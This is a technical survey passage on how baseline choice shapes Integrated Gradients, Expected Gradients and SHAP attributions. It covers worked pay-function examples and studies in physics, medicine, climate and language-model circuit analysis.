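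The principle gives almost no guidance for a linear model. Each feature has a separate effect, $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, and there are no joint effects that a better baseline could remove. Changing the baseline alters the size of these effects but not their number, unless a feature equals its baseline value.

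## The view that missing values should be averaged over real data

A doctor who has no blood sugar reading for a patient considers all the plausible values and roughly how common each one is, rather than assuming a reading of zero. On this view, a missing value is unknown, and a probability distribution describes it better than any single number. A path attribution method should therefore start from many baselines, which can come from the training data, and average the results.

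Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee argue for averaging over real data because supervised learning assumes that training examples and new inputs come from the same distribution. The training examples therefore show which values an unseen pixel or measurement could take. Lelièvre and Chen (2024) took this approach with recordings of brain activity in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, because activity in a resting brain is rarely zero.

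### From one baseline to a distribution

Erion and colleagues introduced Expected Gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. It is the average of Integrated Gradients over baselines from a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big] = \int \left((x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right) p_D(x')\,dx' .$$

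Calculating this directly is expensive. With 200 baselines and 50 steps for each, a single explanation takes 10,000 gradients. But the inner integral is also an average, over positions $\alpha$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ does not depend on $\alpha$, so it can move inside, and the two averages become one:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

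To estimate it, a program picks a random training example as the baseline and a random position on the line from there to the input. It computes the gradient at that position, multiplies it by $x_i - x_i'$, and averages over $k$ draws. Each draw requires one gradient, so 10,000 gradients can cover 10,000 baselines, instead of 200 baselines with 50 gradients each.

The Expected Gradients estimate converges slowly. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found that it was further from satisfying completeness than Integrated Gradients with the same number of samples. The pay example, $F = x_1x_2$ at two hours and a wage of 3, shows why. Suppose half the jobs in the data are one hour at a wage of 2 and half are four hours at a wage of 5. Hours get 2.5 from the first baseline and −8 from the second, so their Expected Gradients attribution is −2.75. With 100 draws the standard error is about 0.53, and halving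 it takes 400 draws. A 100-step sum from the first baseline alone is off by only 0.005.

Nearly all of the random error in this example comes from differences between baselines rather than from position on the path, so it is more efficient to use a new baseline for each gradient. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) also warns that averaging works less well when the baseline distribution has a large variance.

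### Completeness relative to the average output

Averaging the completeness equation over the baselines gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big].$$

The attributions for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. If a model predicts a 35 per cent risk for one patient and 12 per cent on average, that patient's attributions add up to 23 percentage points.

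For a classifier with many equally common classes, the average probability of any one class is close to zero, so the attributions add up to almost the whole prediction. With two equally common classes, the average is about 0.5, the neutral output. But the classifier may be confident about nearly every baseline and still average 0.5, so no single baseline has to be neutral.

Averaging over real data also makes the method less blind to particular values. A black pixel can get credit because most baseline photographs are not black at that point. In a linear model, however, averaging only moves the blind spot, as it did with black and white baselines, so a feature at its average value in the data gets no credit. This is easier to defend than giving no credit to black pixels, because an average blood pressure does not set a patient apart from others.

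### Experiments with Expected Gradients

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 benchmarks, using synthetic data with correlated features. The benchmarking software kept or removed the features that a method ranked as important, filled the gaps with average, resampled or imputed values, and measured the effect. Expected Gradients did better on 17 of the 18, mostly by 1 to 3 per cent. The reported p-value of 0.00007 assumes that the benchmarks are independent, but they are variations of one test on the same data. Filling gaps with resampled data is also close to how Expected Gradients represents missing features.

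They used Expected Gradients mainly in training, where they added a penalty on the attributions to the objective, for example to make neighbouring pixels receive similar credit. Integrated Gradients would need tens or hundreds of extra gradients per training step. With Expected Gradients, a single draw per example was enough, because the errors average out over many examples. The other examples in the same batch can serve as the baselines.

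In one experiment they trained models to predict ten-year survival from the medical records of only 100 patients at a time, and repeated this 200 times. A penalty that concentrated the credit on a few features gave more accurate predictions than the alternatives. A smoothness penalty more than doubled accuracy on very noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 93 to 85 per cent. These results show that Expected Gradients is useful in training, but not that real data represent missing values better than a black image does, because the competing penalties acted on the plain gradient or the network's weights.

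Training with more baselines takes more computation. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), training the image network ResNet-50 with 32 baselines per image took about 130 times as much computation as training it with the study's own attribution method.

### Gaussian baselines and SmoothGrad

The baselines do not have to be real data. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) lists Gaussian noise around the input as a common choice. Each baseline is then $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where the entries of $\varepsilon$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Since $x_i - x_i' = -\varepsilon_i$ and the point on the path is $x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon$, the formula becomes

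$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, whose published version omits the minus sign, point out that this resembles SmoothGrad, a method that adds noise to an image several times and averages the resulting heat maps. One version of SmoothGrad computes

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

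SmoothGrad always takes the gradient at the noisy end of the path, and it multiplies by the noisy pixel value instead of the difference from the baseline. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee suggest that the connection may explain why SmoothGrad's heat maps look smooth. Independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer rely on one pixel to represent a whole group.

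The two methods can still give very different results. In the pay example, SmoothGrad gives 6 to hours and 6 to the wage, a total of twice the pay. Expected Gradients with Gaussian baselines gives zero to both. The average pay over the baselines is 6, the same as the pay for the job, so there is no difference to explain. It gives zero to every feature of a linear model for the same reason. Noise centred on the input is therefore a poor way to represent not knowing the input.

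### Background events in particle physics

Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, compared a zero baseline with realistic ones. They trained a network to separate signal events, in which particle collisions produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks, from the far more common background events, which come from known processes. They argue that zero is a poor baseline in physics because some quantities can never be zero, an angle of zero is a specific direction, and an event with every measurement at zero corresponds to no physical object.

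They simulated about a million events, with ten kinds of background process. For the averaged baseline, they used 200 background events, about 20 from each process, as baselines and ran Integrated Gradients from each one to 5,000 signal events. They averaged the attributions, once weighting the ten processes equally and once in proportion to how often each occurs in the collider.

To compare the resulting rankings, they retrained the network on only the top-ranked features. With fewer than about 15 features, both averaged baselines gave higher accuracy and sensitivity to the new particles than the zero baseline. The weighted average did slightly better than the unweighted one. All three rankings put total transverse momentum first, which makes sense because heavy particles release a lot of energy. But the zero baseline and the unweighted average also placed the masses of particle jets in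 the top five, although these masses hardly separate signal from background. A test that removed features from the input gave no clear pattern, probably because many features contained overlapping information.

The study supports realistic baselines over zeros for this kind of data. It cannot show that averaging helped, because no comparison used a single background event or the mean of those events. Also, retraining measures how informative the selected features are, but the original network may have relied on others.

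### Which data to average over

Bardhan and colleagues left the signal events out of their baselines because they wanted to know what distinguishes signal from background, but sampling from all the events would also have been reasonable. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee ask whether using a baseline distribution has "simply postponed the problem", since the user must now choose the distribution.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with SHAP, a family of methods that calculate Shapley values and fill in missing features from a sample of data. The attributions for a simple linear model changed drastically when the sample went from one row of zeros to 100 rows with values spread evenly between 0 and 10. The attribution of feature $i$ is $w_ix_i$ with the row of zeros and about $w_i(x_i - 5)$ with the 100 rows, so it changes sign when $x_i$ is between 0 and 5.

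The table shows how the credit for the two-hour job at a wage of 3, which pays 6, depends on the jobs it is compared with.

| Baselines (hours, wage) | Average pay at baselines | Credit to hours | Credit to wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short jobs only, (1, 2) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Long jobs only, (4, 5) | 20 | −8 | −6 |
| Half of each, attributions averaged | 11 | −2.75 | −2.25 |
| A single average job, (2.5, 3.5) | 8.75 | −1.625 | −1.125 |

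The mix of jobs also matters. If three quarters of them were short, hours would get −0.125 instead of −2.75. Training data often have a different mix from the population in which people use the model. In the EEG study of depression, for example, half of the participants had the condition, far more than in the general public.

A larger sample reduces random variation but does not settle which population to use. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, used SHAP on hospital records and found that the attributions and the rankings of variables changed from one random sample to another. The changes shrank as the samples grew, and the rankings were most stable for the most and least important variables. But a different background dataset also changes the distribution the method approximates, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points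 out.

### The average input and the average attribution

The last row of the table uses the average of the data as the only baseline. This saves computation but can give different attributions from Expected Gradients when the model is nonlinear. For the pay function, each attribution differs from its Expected Gradients value by half the covariance between hours and wages in the baselines. The longer jobs are also better paid, so the covariance is positive. It is 2.25, which makes the difference 1.125. If hours and wages were uncorrelated, the two methods would give the same attributions for this function.

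*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves the corresponding result for SHAP. The SHAP values for a background distribution are the average of the attributions computed with each of its baselines, so averaging the baselines before computing attributions is generally wrong.

Expected Gradients can score much higher than a mean baseline on medical images. Geiger and colleagues compared a baseline made from the mean of all the normal training scans with Expected Gradients over 50 randomly chosen normal scans. They measured how well the attributions matched the marked diseased regions, where 1 is a perfect score. On brain scans, the mean baseline scored 0.18 and Expected Gradients 0.37. The gap was much smaller for oesophagus recordings (0.21 against 0.24) and chest X-rays (0.11 against 0.12).

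Averaging the attributions can also give zero to a feature that affects the output. Suppose the baselines for the same job are $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 3)$, so everyone earns the same wage, but half of the people work one hour less than in this job and half work one hour more. Hours get 3 from the first baseline and −3 from the second, which average to zero. The wage gets zero from both because it never changes.

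Completeness still holds, because the average pay at the baselines is 6, the same as for this job. Zero is correct if the question is why this person earns more or less than average. But it could mislead someone who wants to know whether the model uses hours, since pay in these data differs only because of hours.

This kind of cancellation also occurs in practice. *AtP* (2024), a study of how to find the components of a language model that produce a given behaviour, reports that positive and negative effects frequently cancel across a distribution of inputs. It measures this with a cancellation ratio,

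$$1 - \frac{\big|\sum_j I_j\big|}{\sum_j |I_j|},$$

where $I_j$ is the effect in case $j$. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely, as the effects of hours do in the pay example. The study averages the sizes of the effects and ignores their signs. Doing the same here would give hours 3, but the attributions would no longer add up to a difference in the model's output.

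### Realistic baselines and unrealistic paths

A photograph of a truck is a realistic baseline, unlike a black image, but the straight path from it to a photograph of a dog still passes through blends of the two. In a medical record that stores each blood type as a separate 0 or 1, the halfway point between two patients can be half type A and half type B. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee note that such blends would belong to the training distribution only under a "strange convexity assumption". *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) replaces the straight line with a curved path that stays close to realistic images, because linear blends tend to fall outside the data distribution.

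Geiger and colleagues argue that the problem is especially serious in medicine, because a random scan comes from another patient whose anatomy does not line up, and the disease may be only a subtle change in normal tissue. In their experiments, Expected Gradients with 50 random training scans had no consistent advantage over a zero baseline. Its attributions matched the diseased regions slightly better on the oesophagus recordings (0.22 against 0.19), equally well on the chest X-rays, and worse on the brain scans (0.35 against 0.39). On the brain scans, 75 per cent of its attribution fell outside the diseased region, compared with 65 per cent for zeros. In deletion tests on ordinary photographs, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found that training-data baselines and uniform noise both did well.

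The method also ignores what is known about the input. If a five-year-old's height is missing, a doctor would consider the heights of other five-year-olds, but random draws from the data would include adults' heights. *RelShap* (2026) describes the same problem in SHAP, where filling in the missing features independently breaks their relationship with the known ones. Sarpong and Commey explain that the alternative is to condition on the known features, which gives the same result only if the features are independent and requires estimates that are hard to make when there are many features. The argument from uncertainty therefore supports using a conditional distribution instead of the one that Expected Gradients uses.

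Attributions can depend on how a model treats unrealistic inputs even when every point on the path is realistic. Suppose two thermometers always agree, and one model outputs the first reading while another outputs the second. The models make identical predictions on all real data. The two readings are equal at every point on the straight path from the baseline $(1, 1)$ to the input $(3, 3)$. But the first model's attributions are 2 and 0, and the second model's are 0 and 2, because a partial derivative measures what would happen if one reading changed alone.

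*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) treats a similar result as a failure. Integrated Gradients gave credit to a variable that should have had none, because the model responded to it only outside the real data. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer deciding which thermometer to repair would want the two models to have different attributions, while a scientist studying the weather would probably not.

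### Other sets of baselines

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, also average over many baselines but build them from the input itself. To make each baseline, their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, starts from a default input such as all zeros and restores the actual values of a random group of image patches. It then runs Integrated Gradients from each partly restored image to the full image and averages the results. The random groups imitate the coalitions in the Shapley value, which are the groups of players already present when another player joins.

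They tested it on small maze games for which they could compute exact Shapley values. In all four versions of the game, the method's rankings were closer to the exact ones than rankings from random, zero or mean baselines. On 500 photographs, removing the pixels it ranked highest had about the same effect as removing those ranked highest with the zero and mean baselines.

The method does not reproduce the size of the Shapley values. In a linear model with many features, each feature already has its actual value in about half of the baselines and gets no credit from those, so its average attribution is only about half its Shapley value. Liu, Chen and colleagues say they want only the relative sizes. Their proof makes every group size equally likely, but their algorithm strongly favours the smallest and largest groups. With 12 players, as in their smaller game, about nine in ten baselines are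 either the default input or the full input with one player missing.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, object to giving every baseline the same weight. For each baseline, their method ranks the pixels by attribution and counts how many of the top ones it has to mask to halve the class score. The baseline's weight is inversely proportional to that count, so a baseline that needs 100 pixels counts four times as much as one that needs 400. The weights, and therefore the average output that the attributions are relative to, change from one photograph to the next.

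Across seven networks, weighting the baselines unequally instead of equally lowered the average score on a deletion test from 0.058 to 0.043, where lower is better, but raised the time per image from 0.60 to 3.45 seconds. The method chooses its weights with a kind of deletion test, so we should expect it to do well on one. The six baselines were plain colours and noise, so the experiment does not show whether weighting would improve an average over real photographs.

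Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, keep a distribution of baselines but give each input only one baseline from it. They choose the pairs by optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible overall. With a single feature, this pairs values at the same percentile, such as the 90th percentile of the data with the 90th percentile of the reference distribution. In the ideal case, the attribution is Integrated Gradients from the matched baseline. For images, they approximate the matching with a generative model. Because each input has only one baseline, attributions from different baselines can't cancel. But the user still has to choose the reference distribution, which may be plain Gaussian noise, and errors in the generative model affect the explanation.

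## The view that the baseline states a comparison

Averaging over real data still requires the user to choose which data, and some researchers do not regard that choice as a flaw. They hold that no input represents an absence of information, and that a baseline is one side of a comparison. On this view, attributions explain why the model gave one output rather than another, so the user should choose the baseline according to the comparison they want to make. For instance, a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what separates them from the people the bank accepted.

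### Contrast with normal cases

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, take this view from cognitive psychology. They cite several works, including Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory (1986), which argue that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with one or more normal ones. What counts as normal depends on the context, and the person giving an explanation may have a different norm in mind from the person receiving it. The normal case should also be relevant. For example, if grading software gives an essay a B+, Merrick and Taly suggest comparing it with the essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted.

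Their smallest example shows how much attributions depend on the comparison. A moving company scores applicants on whether they are male and whether they are good at lifting, but its model gives every man a 1 and every woman a 0. Ten per cent of the applicants are women who lift badly, 40 per cent are men who lift badly and 50 per cent are men who lift well. For a man who lifts well, being male gets an attribution of only 0.1 when he is compared with a random applicant, because nine in ten applicants are also male. It gets 0.5 when he is compared with a made-up population in which every combination of features is equally common, and it would get 1 if he were compared with the women alone. Lifting correctly gets zero in all three comparisons, because the model ignores it.

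SHAP's original definition instead gives each feature 0.05. It fills in a missing feature from applicants who share the known ones, like the doctor who guesses a child's height from the heights of other children. In this pool every good lifter is a man, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict a score of 1, and lifting gets credit. Merrick and Taly reject this definition because the explanation doesn't show that the model uses only sex. Someone who thinks of a missing feature as an unknown value could defend it. The two views conflict here because no fixed set of baselines can reproduce the conditional result.

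### The averaging theorem

Merrick and Taly prove, for any distribution of baselines, that the Shapley values against the whole group are the average of those against each member. Let $D$ be the baseline distribution. The value of a set of features $S$ is the average rise in score when those features take their actual values and the rest come from a random baseline $x'$:

$$v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x_S; x'_{N \setminus S}) - F(x')\big].$$

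The theorem states that the Shapley value of feature $i$ in this game is

$$\phi_i(v_D) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{BS}_i(x, x')\big],$$

where $\mathrm{BS}_i(x, x')$ is its Baseline Shapley attribution from the single baseline $x'$. For the proof, note that $v_D(S)$ is already an average of single-baseline values. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between such values, with weights that do not depend on the baseline, so the average can move outside the sum. Integrated Gradients needs no such theorem, because Expected Gradients is an average over baselines by definition.

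Several attribution methods average the same one-to-one comparisons with different weights. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, weights baselines by how common they are in the data, while the older method IME can be read as weighting all possible inputs equally. The theorem also lets a user measure the sampling error. With $N$ baselines whose attributions have standard deviation $s$, the 95 per cent confidence interval is the mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{N}$.

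### Loans and bicycles

Merrick and Taly tried this on three models, each an ensemble of decision trees with five features. They used Baseline Shapley because Integrated Gradients cannot explain decision trees. Their results are relevant to the choice of comparison for either method, but they did not test Integrated Gradients.

Merrick and Taly studied a model that predicts whether a borrower from the lending company Lending Club will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, so the applicant was rejected under a rule that accepts the safest 15 per cent. To explain the score, they compared the applicant with everyone who applied, and then only with those accepted under the rule.

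| Compared with | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Debt, credit score and income seem irrelevant in the comparison with all applicants, most of whom the rule also rejected. In the comparison with accepted applicants, they account for 0.07 of the 0.23 difference in risk. Merrick and Taly conclude that the usual comparison would mislead someone about these three features. However, the number of recently opened accounts gets by far the largest attribution in both comparisons, so the better comparison adds minor reasons but doesn't change the main one.

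Another model predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour. For 9 p.m. one day in May 2012 it predicted 210 rentals, against an average of 151. Averaged over all baselines, the attribution was 3 for the hour of day and 47 for the temperature, which suggests that the hour hardly mattered. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly sorted the baselines into five groups, with similar attributions within each group.

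| Share of baselines | Average predicted rentals | Credit to hour | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |
| All | 151 | 3 | 47 |

Nine in the evening is a far better time for rentals than the quietest hours, presumably at night, and far worse than the busiest. The mean of 3 is a correct answer to "why more than average?", but few people planning a bicycle scheme would want to know only that. The mean is also hard to estimate. The interval for the hour ran from −36 to 15 with 100 random baselines, and still ran from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

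Some comparisons are useless. The third model predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. When Merrick and Taly drew baselines uniformly from all possible values, the absence of capital gains explained nearly all of one person's low score, with an attribution of −0.79. Over 90 per cent of the people in the data have no capital gains, but almost every baseline drawn this way had some.

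### One temperature map and four comparisons

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, made the same case for Integrated Gradients, using a climate model. They start with a linear model, where the attribution for a baseline $x'$ is $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, which reduces to the familiar product $w_ix_i$ only when the baseline is zero. Even a linear model, which is easy to understand, therefore has no single correct attribution. They conclude that the need for a baseline comes from dividing up a prediction, not from the complexity of neural networks.

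Their network takes a map of the year's average surface air temperature in 10,512 grid cells and estimates how much of the global average temperature is due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanoes. It has to separate this part from natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The data came from 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 with the same outside influences but different natural swings, so averaging over the simulations gave the correct answer for each year. The network has two hidden layers, of eight and five units. After training on 70 simulations, it had an average error of 0.068 °C on the other ten.

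Mamalakis and colleagues then explained one prediction, 15.4 °C for the 2022 map of one simulation, against four baselines. All except the zero map came from the same simulation.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with most credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
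| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Each row corresponds to a question that a scientist could ask. The 1850–1880 baseline shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the early industrial period, and the 2070–2100 baseline shows which regions made 2022 cooler than the end of the century. The Himalayas are among the most important regions in both comparisons but not in the comparison with zero, where the deep tropics get much of the credit.

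Mamalakis and colleagues take the attributions from the zero baseline as a sign that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics keeps the planet from being at 0 °C. But they also describe the task as nearly linear, and in a linear model each attribution is a fixed weight times the input's distance from the baseline. Tropical temperatures are far above 0 °C, so the tropics get large attributions even if their weights are ordinary. A zero map is also an odd baseline, since it represents a planet at 0 °C everywhere.

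The other comparisons are more revealing because the distances are physically meaningful. High latitudes warmed a great deal between 1850–1880 and 2022, so $x_i - x_i'$ is large there, but they received almost no credit. The network must therefore have been insensitive to them. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there naturally vary too much to be reliable evidence of the global trend. The 2025 map has a strong El Niño-type pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, and the attributions did not highlight it, which is consistent with a network that has learned to ignore such swings. A baseline without that pattern, or with the same pattern as the input, could not have tested this.

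They also ran Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks, and got almost identical maps whenever the baseline was the same. They warn that researchers who compare two methods with different baselines may attribute a difference in the results to the methods when it comes from asking a different question with each baseline. It is easy to use different baselines by accident, because some methods, including gradient times input, always use a baseline of zero.

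Attributions for successive comparisons do not always add up to those for the overall comparison. In a linear model, the attributions for 2022 against 1850 plus those for 2100 against 2022 equal the attributions for 2100 against 1850. Integrated Gradients does not guarantee this when features interact. In the pay example, the attributions for the job $(2, 3)$ were 2 and 3 against $(1, 1)$, and 3 and 3 against $(0, 0)$. The attributions for the smaller job $(1, 1)$ against $(0, 0)$ are one half and one half. Adding these to 2 and 3 gives 2.5 and 3.5, not 3 and 3. The straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 3)$ does not pass through $(1, 1)$, so the two routes integrate different gradients.

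### Comparisons hidden in a method

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* extends the argument from baselines to whole methods. The study uses the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for a simplified heated fluid that are a standard example of chaos. A small network learned to forecast the system's state a short time ahead. Because the exact equations are known, the study could calculate what each kind of explanation would be if the network had learned the physics perfectly. It calculated one reference from the derivative alone, another from the derivative times the state, and a third from the derivative averaged along a path from the mean state.

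The explanation methods fell into the same three groups. Plain gradients matched the derivative, gradient times input matched the derivative times the state, and Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values matched the path average. Excluding one variant, attribution sizes had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference of the same type and 0.19 to 0.33 with references of another type. The study concludes that the methods answer different questions and do not approximate one true explanation.

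The study also describes how a programmer can change the comparison without noticing. In the original units of the Lorenz system, the fixed zero baseline of gradient times input is a resting state that the system never visits. If the programmer first rescales the data to have a mean of zero, as is common in machine learning, zero becomes the average state. For weather models, the study suggests choosing the baseline more deliberately, for example by using the normal conditions for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another forecast from the same ensemble. It also recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution.

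The experiment used only the mean state as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, so it compares methods, not baselines. Its physical reference uses the same mean state, so close agreement with that reference cannot show that the mean was a good choice. The explanations matched the physics least in the stable regions of the system, where the network's forecasts were best, so a sensible comparison and an accurate forecast do not guarantee that the network reached its answer for the right physical reasons.

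### Baselines from a rival class

Someone asking why a classifier chose "apple" may want to know why it did not choose "orange". The answer should then be about colour, since both fruits are round. If the alternative is "banana", shape matters. A simple approach keeps a black baseline and explains the apple score minus the orange score. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) object that the orange score will probably stay near zero along the path from a black image to a photograph of an apple. Subtracting it then changes almost nothing, so the explanation is nearly the same whichever alternative the user names.

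They put the rival into the baseline instead. The ideal baseline is the realistic image of the rival class that is closest to the input. Since the training data rarely contain a close match, they look for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert - \log R(x') - \log S_c(x'),$$

where $R(x')$ is the probability that the image is realistic and $S_c(x')$ is the classifier's probability for the rival class $c$. A generative adversarial network finds it. This is a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Shih and colleagues add the classifier being explained to the training, so that the generator has to produce images which that particular classifier assigns to the rival class.

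To explain why a classifier reads a handwritten digit as a 0 and not a 6, the generator turns the 0 into a 6, which serves as the baseline. It keeps the C-shaped stroke that the two digits share, erases the top right of the 0 and closes the lower loop. The shared stroke has the same value in the input and the baseline, so it gets no attribution. This is the correct result for this comparison, because a stroke that both digits have cannot explain why the classifier preferred one of them. Giving no attribution to unchanged pixels is a flaw with a black baseline, because black pixels then get none even when they matter to the prediction.

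To measure this, Shih and colleagues used images made by pasting objects onto background scenes, with each pairing as its own class. When two classes differ only in the object or only in the scene, the credit should go to the part that differs. They divided the average attribution in the shared area by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better. Integrated Gradients scored 1.591 with a zero baseline and 0.747 with theirs. Using real training images of the rival class as baselines, either the nearest one or random ones, gave about 0.85, so most of the improvement came from using the rival class. When only the scene differed, even their baseline scored 1.027, so the shared object still got slightly more credit than the background.

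The generator is also a second model whose errors can affect the explanation. Shih and colleagues tested the heat maps on handwritten digits by replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and the maps changed as they should. When they repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier, the maps barely changed, so those maps did not reflect the classifier's behavior. They add that the quality of the baselines depends on the number of classes and the number of images per class.

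### Altered prompts inside language models

Researchers who study the internals of language models routinely use comparisons. They look for a circuit, a small set of internal components and connections that is enough to produce a behaviour. The standard test, activation patching, uses an original prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which a model continues with "are", and an altered one, such as "The key on the cabinet", which it continues with "is". The researcher runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the output of one component with its value from the altered prompt, and measures how much the prediction changes. This requires a separate run for every component or connection, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections.

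Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, estimate all these effects at once with integrated gradients, using the altered prompt as the baseline. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the embeddings of the original and altered prompts. The connection from component $u$ to component $v$ gets the score

$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big),$$

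where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. An earlier shortcut used only the gradient at the original prompt, which can be zero for an important connection. Five steps were enough in practice. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, the circuits from the averaged gradients reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from the shortcut. The scores do not inherit completeness, however. The formula uses the total change in a component's output as if the output changed at a constant rate along the path, and inside a network it generally does not.

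An altered prompt avoids some of the problems that Liu and colleagues found with zero embeddings in LLaMA-3.2. It is a normal sentence of the same length with most of its words unchanged, so the points on the path stay closer to real text. It also makes the comparison precise. The pair above isolates how the model tracks singular and plural. Changing "keys" to "dogs" would not do this, because the answer would still be "are".

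The choice of alteration matters more or less depending on what else it changes. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences, which can fill in a hidden amino acid by finding another copy of the same stretch elsewhere in the protein. To make baselines, they swapped the other copy's amino acids for the most similar ones, swapped half of them for the least similar ones, shuffled them, or masked them. The resulting circuits shared a common core but differed in size, and similar swaps gave the smallest. About 83 per cent of the neurons found with similar swaps also appeared with shuffling. The circuits overlap because all four alterations destroy the repetition and so set up nearly the same comparison.

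*CircuitSteer* (2026) found much greater sensitivity when the contrasting prompts differed in other ways as well. Using Gemma-2-2B, the study kept the prompts that show a behaviour fixed and changed only the contrasting prompts. For one task, switching to unrelated web text left an overlap of 0.07 between the sets of connections, where 1 means identical, although the overall direction of the effect inside the model stayed similar. The study tested sycophancy with multiple-choice questions, and the search failed when the contrasting prompts lacked that format. The method scores components by how their probabilities differ between two sets of prompts, not by path integrals, but it depends on a contrast in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise warns that different ways of altering a prompt can yield different circuits for the same model and task.

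One response is to standardise the comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark that supplies one fixed altered input for each example, so that every team uses the same comparison. Other methods now score higher than integrated gradients on this benchmark. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a model to learn which components matter, and their method scored 5.6 on the leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It still learns from pairs of original and altered prompts, so it also depends on the choice of comparison.

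Attribution methods can also disagree when they make the same comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, gave the same minimally altered prompts to integrated gradients and to a variant that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, on five models and six tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks. Removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and processing blocks hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A precise comparison, such as one between singular and plural, can therefore produce a circuit made up mostly of general-purpose components.

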